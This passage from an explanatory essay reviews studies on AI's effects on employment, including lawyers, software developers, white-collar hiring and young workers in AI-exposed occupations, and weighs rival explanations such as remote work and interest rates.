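Chang also argues that if AI threatened lawyers' jobs, employment would already be falling. Instead, 93.4 per cent of 2024 law graduates found work within ten months, the highest rate on record, and law firms hired over 12 per cent more people than in 2023. These figures are too early to settle the question. In a 2024 survey, only 30 per cent of American lawyers used AI, up from 11 per cent a year before. Large firms mostly recruit from their own summer interns, and they chose many of the interns in the class of 2024 before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, predicted in 2024 that AI could save each lawyer up to 200 hours a year, roughly a tenth of a full-time year. Slow adoption is the simplest explanation for lawyers' steady employment up to 2024.

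### Torsten Slok's "Jevons employment effect"

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, extended the argument to all professional work in April 2026. He argues that as AI makes legal, consulting and financial services cheaper, customers buy more of them and those fields gain firms and workers, which he calls the Jevons employment effect. Angelo (2026) reports in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* that Slok also pointed to a fall in unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24, from 9.2 per cent in September 2025 to 5.6 per cent in March 2026, which he credited to graduates starting their own companies.

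Angelo objects that graduates starting companies is different from law firms and accountants hiring more staff. Accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs while the accounting industry grew, and the gains went to a smaller number of better-qualified accountants. But Angelo also cites a December 2025 report from the investment company Vanguard, which found that jobs and real wages grew faster in the hundred or so occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market.

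Slok has since tested the idea with Sania Edlich. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to measure how much each occupation uses AI. After 2023, employment in the heavy-use occupations did not change detectably relative to the others, but real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

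The July 2026 study therefore does not support the prediction Slok made in April, at least up to 2025. If AI did cause the fall in pay, that would suggest some people kept their jobs by becoming cheaper to employ. But the fall was steepest among service workers (24.3 per cent) and top earners had no significant loss, which would be odd if the cause were a technology that mainly does office work. Low-paid Americans also got unusually large raises after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown may be the end of that boom. Edlich and Slok show that researchers' measures of exposure to AI disagree most about the occupations with high average scores, which may explain why their wage result is the opposite of Vanguard's.

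### Software developers

Software is a harder test, because firms adopted AI there earlier and more heavily than elsewhere. Lower costs have clearly increased demand for software, but when office workers build their own small applications, as they do at Ramp, the extra demand creates little work for professional programmers.

US job postings for beginner developers fell by 27 per cent in four years while pay for senior developers jumped, according to *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The decline looks larger because the comparison starts in 2022, when technology companies were still in a hiring boom. Employment in computer systems design also peaked late that year and was lower in September 2026.

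Comparing firms with and without AI solves part of that problem, because a general slump affects both. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), firms that adopt AI programming tools hire fewer early-career workers from outside, even though the tools make novices more productive at individual tasks. These firms don't lose or dismiss more of their existing staff, and they favour people with advanced degrees, industry experience and knowledge of the firm. The comparison can't show the effect on the whole economy. If adopters win customers from their rivals, for instance, the rivals may cut jobs that don't appear in the estimates.

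Senior developers are still needed because somebody has to decide what to build, notice when a change doesn't fit, and answer for the system when it breaks. For beginners, demand has so far grown too little to make up for the routine coding that AI now does.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published a count of American white-collar jobs. There were about 31.9 million, compared with the 33.4 million there would have been if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying people off.

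The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the trend line, because more than half of them are jobs that employers never created. The researchers name higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic over-hiring as other possible causes. AI alone also does not fit the timing well. In September 2023, five months after the decline began, only 3.7 per cent of American businesses with employees used AI to produce goods or services, according to the Census Bureau figures that Esposito and Zhang cite. Many more businesses use it now, so AI is a more plausible cause of the decline in 2025 and 2026 than of its start.

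The report's data on entry-level jobs relate more directly to AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), finance, information and professional services produce over 40 per cent of American GDP and are still growing, but have been losing jobs since late 2022. Output per worker in these sectors has therefore risen faster than output. That is the opposite of a Jevons effect in labour, however much of the productivity gain is due to AI.

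### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence about young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no sign of economy-wide job losses up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

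*The Capability Transfer* (2026) breaks the same study's gap into two parts. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the least exposed. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in jobs that AI can't do well, such as much physical work. Employment fell only in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it held steady or grew where they use AI to augment their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, and a general slump in hiring would not obviously produce it.

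Remote work is the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in entry-level employment. Jobs that people can do from home are often the ones that AI can do, and firms find it harder to train a beginner who is never in the office. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler, who studied job postings and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They found that remote work explained the fall better than AI did, but exposure to remote work and exposure to AI had a correlation of 0.7, so their effects are hard to separate. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites another study, of workers aged 20 to 29, in which the link between AI exposure and employment was still negative but no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for remote work and a recession. The data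 may have been too noisy to confirm a real effect.

Comparisons between employers again suggest that AI has reduced junior employment. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) cites a study of firms that advertised for people to bring generative AI into their operations. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms, because they hired more slowly, while senior employment showed no break in trend. However, these firms may differ from others in many ways, and some may have over-hired more during the pandemic.

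In a 2025 study of Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. They could rule out changes of more than 2 per cent two years after workers' jobs adopted them. The study covers workers of all ages, so a large effect on the few who are just starting out is still possible. But it makes a large effect on all workers unlikely in the period before AI agents came into wide use.

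The harm to beginners could eventually reduce the number of experienced workers too. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* reports that managers are less willing to use AI in place of a new entry-level employee when a task is more complex, by about half a point on a five-point scale. But people learn to do complex tasks by starting with simple ones. *Execution and Evaluation* points out that if firms stop hiring beginners now, the number of experienced workers will fall only when those missing recruits would have become senior. Employers may then be short of people for the complex tasks they still want people to do.

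### Whether losses appear before new work does

Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses show up in the statistics before job creation does. An established firm already has customers and a queue of work, so it can cut hours as soon as AI is good enough. A new firm has to build, test and sell a product before it needs staff, and its founder may do the early work without drawing a wage.

They find a similar division in the computing era. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms lost a net of nearly a million. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 per cent of all payroll workers. New firms always create jobs and old ones often shed them, so this alone doesn't show that computers caused either change. The industries most exposed to automation did lose jobs at existing firms in the early 1980s, but the estimates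 of later growth at newer firms are too imprecise to confirm that this growth made up for the loss.

Esposito and Zhang also simulate an economy in which AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and new projects become easier to start. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent and recover in about three years. If it spreads over seven years, which is closer to the actual pace of adoption, hours fall by only 0.23 per cent, which would barely show in national statistics, and recover in just under seven years.

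American data up to the first quarter of 2026 fit this account. Industries more exposed to language models did not clearly lose more jobs at existing workplaces than other industries, and they did not hire more at new ones. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. Other studies find 10 to 20 per cent more new firms in industries where AI can help founders, but many of those firms are small and some may never employ anyone.

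Both authors work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, so their employer benefits from the idea that AI creates new human work. Their model's results are less reassuring. In one version, paid hours after fifteen years are 2.3 per cent higher than without AI if people don't choose to work less as they become richer, and 0.6 per cent lower if they cut back substantially. The model assumes that every new product will still need people to check results and do maintenance, so it doesn't cover what would happen if machines did those tasks too.
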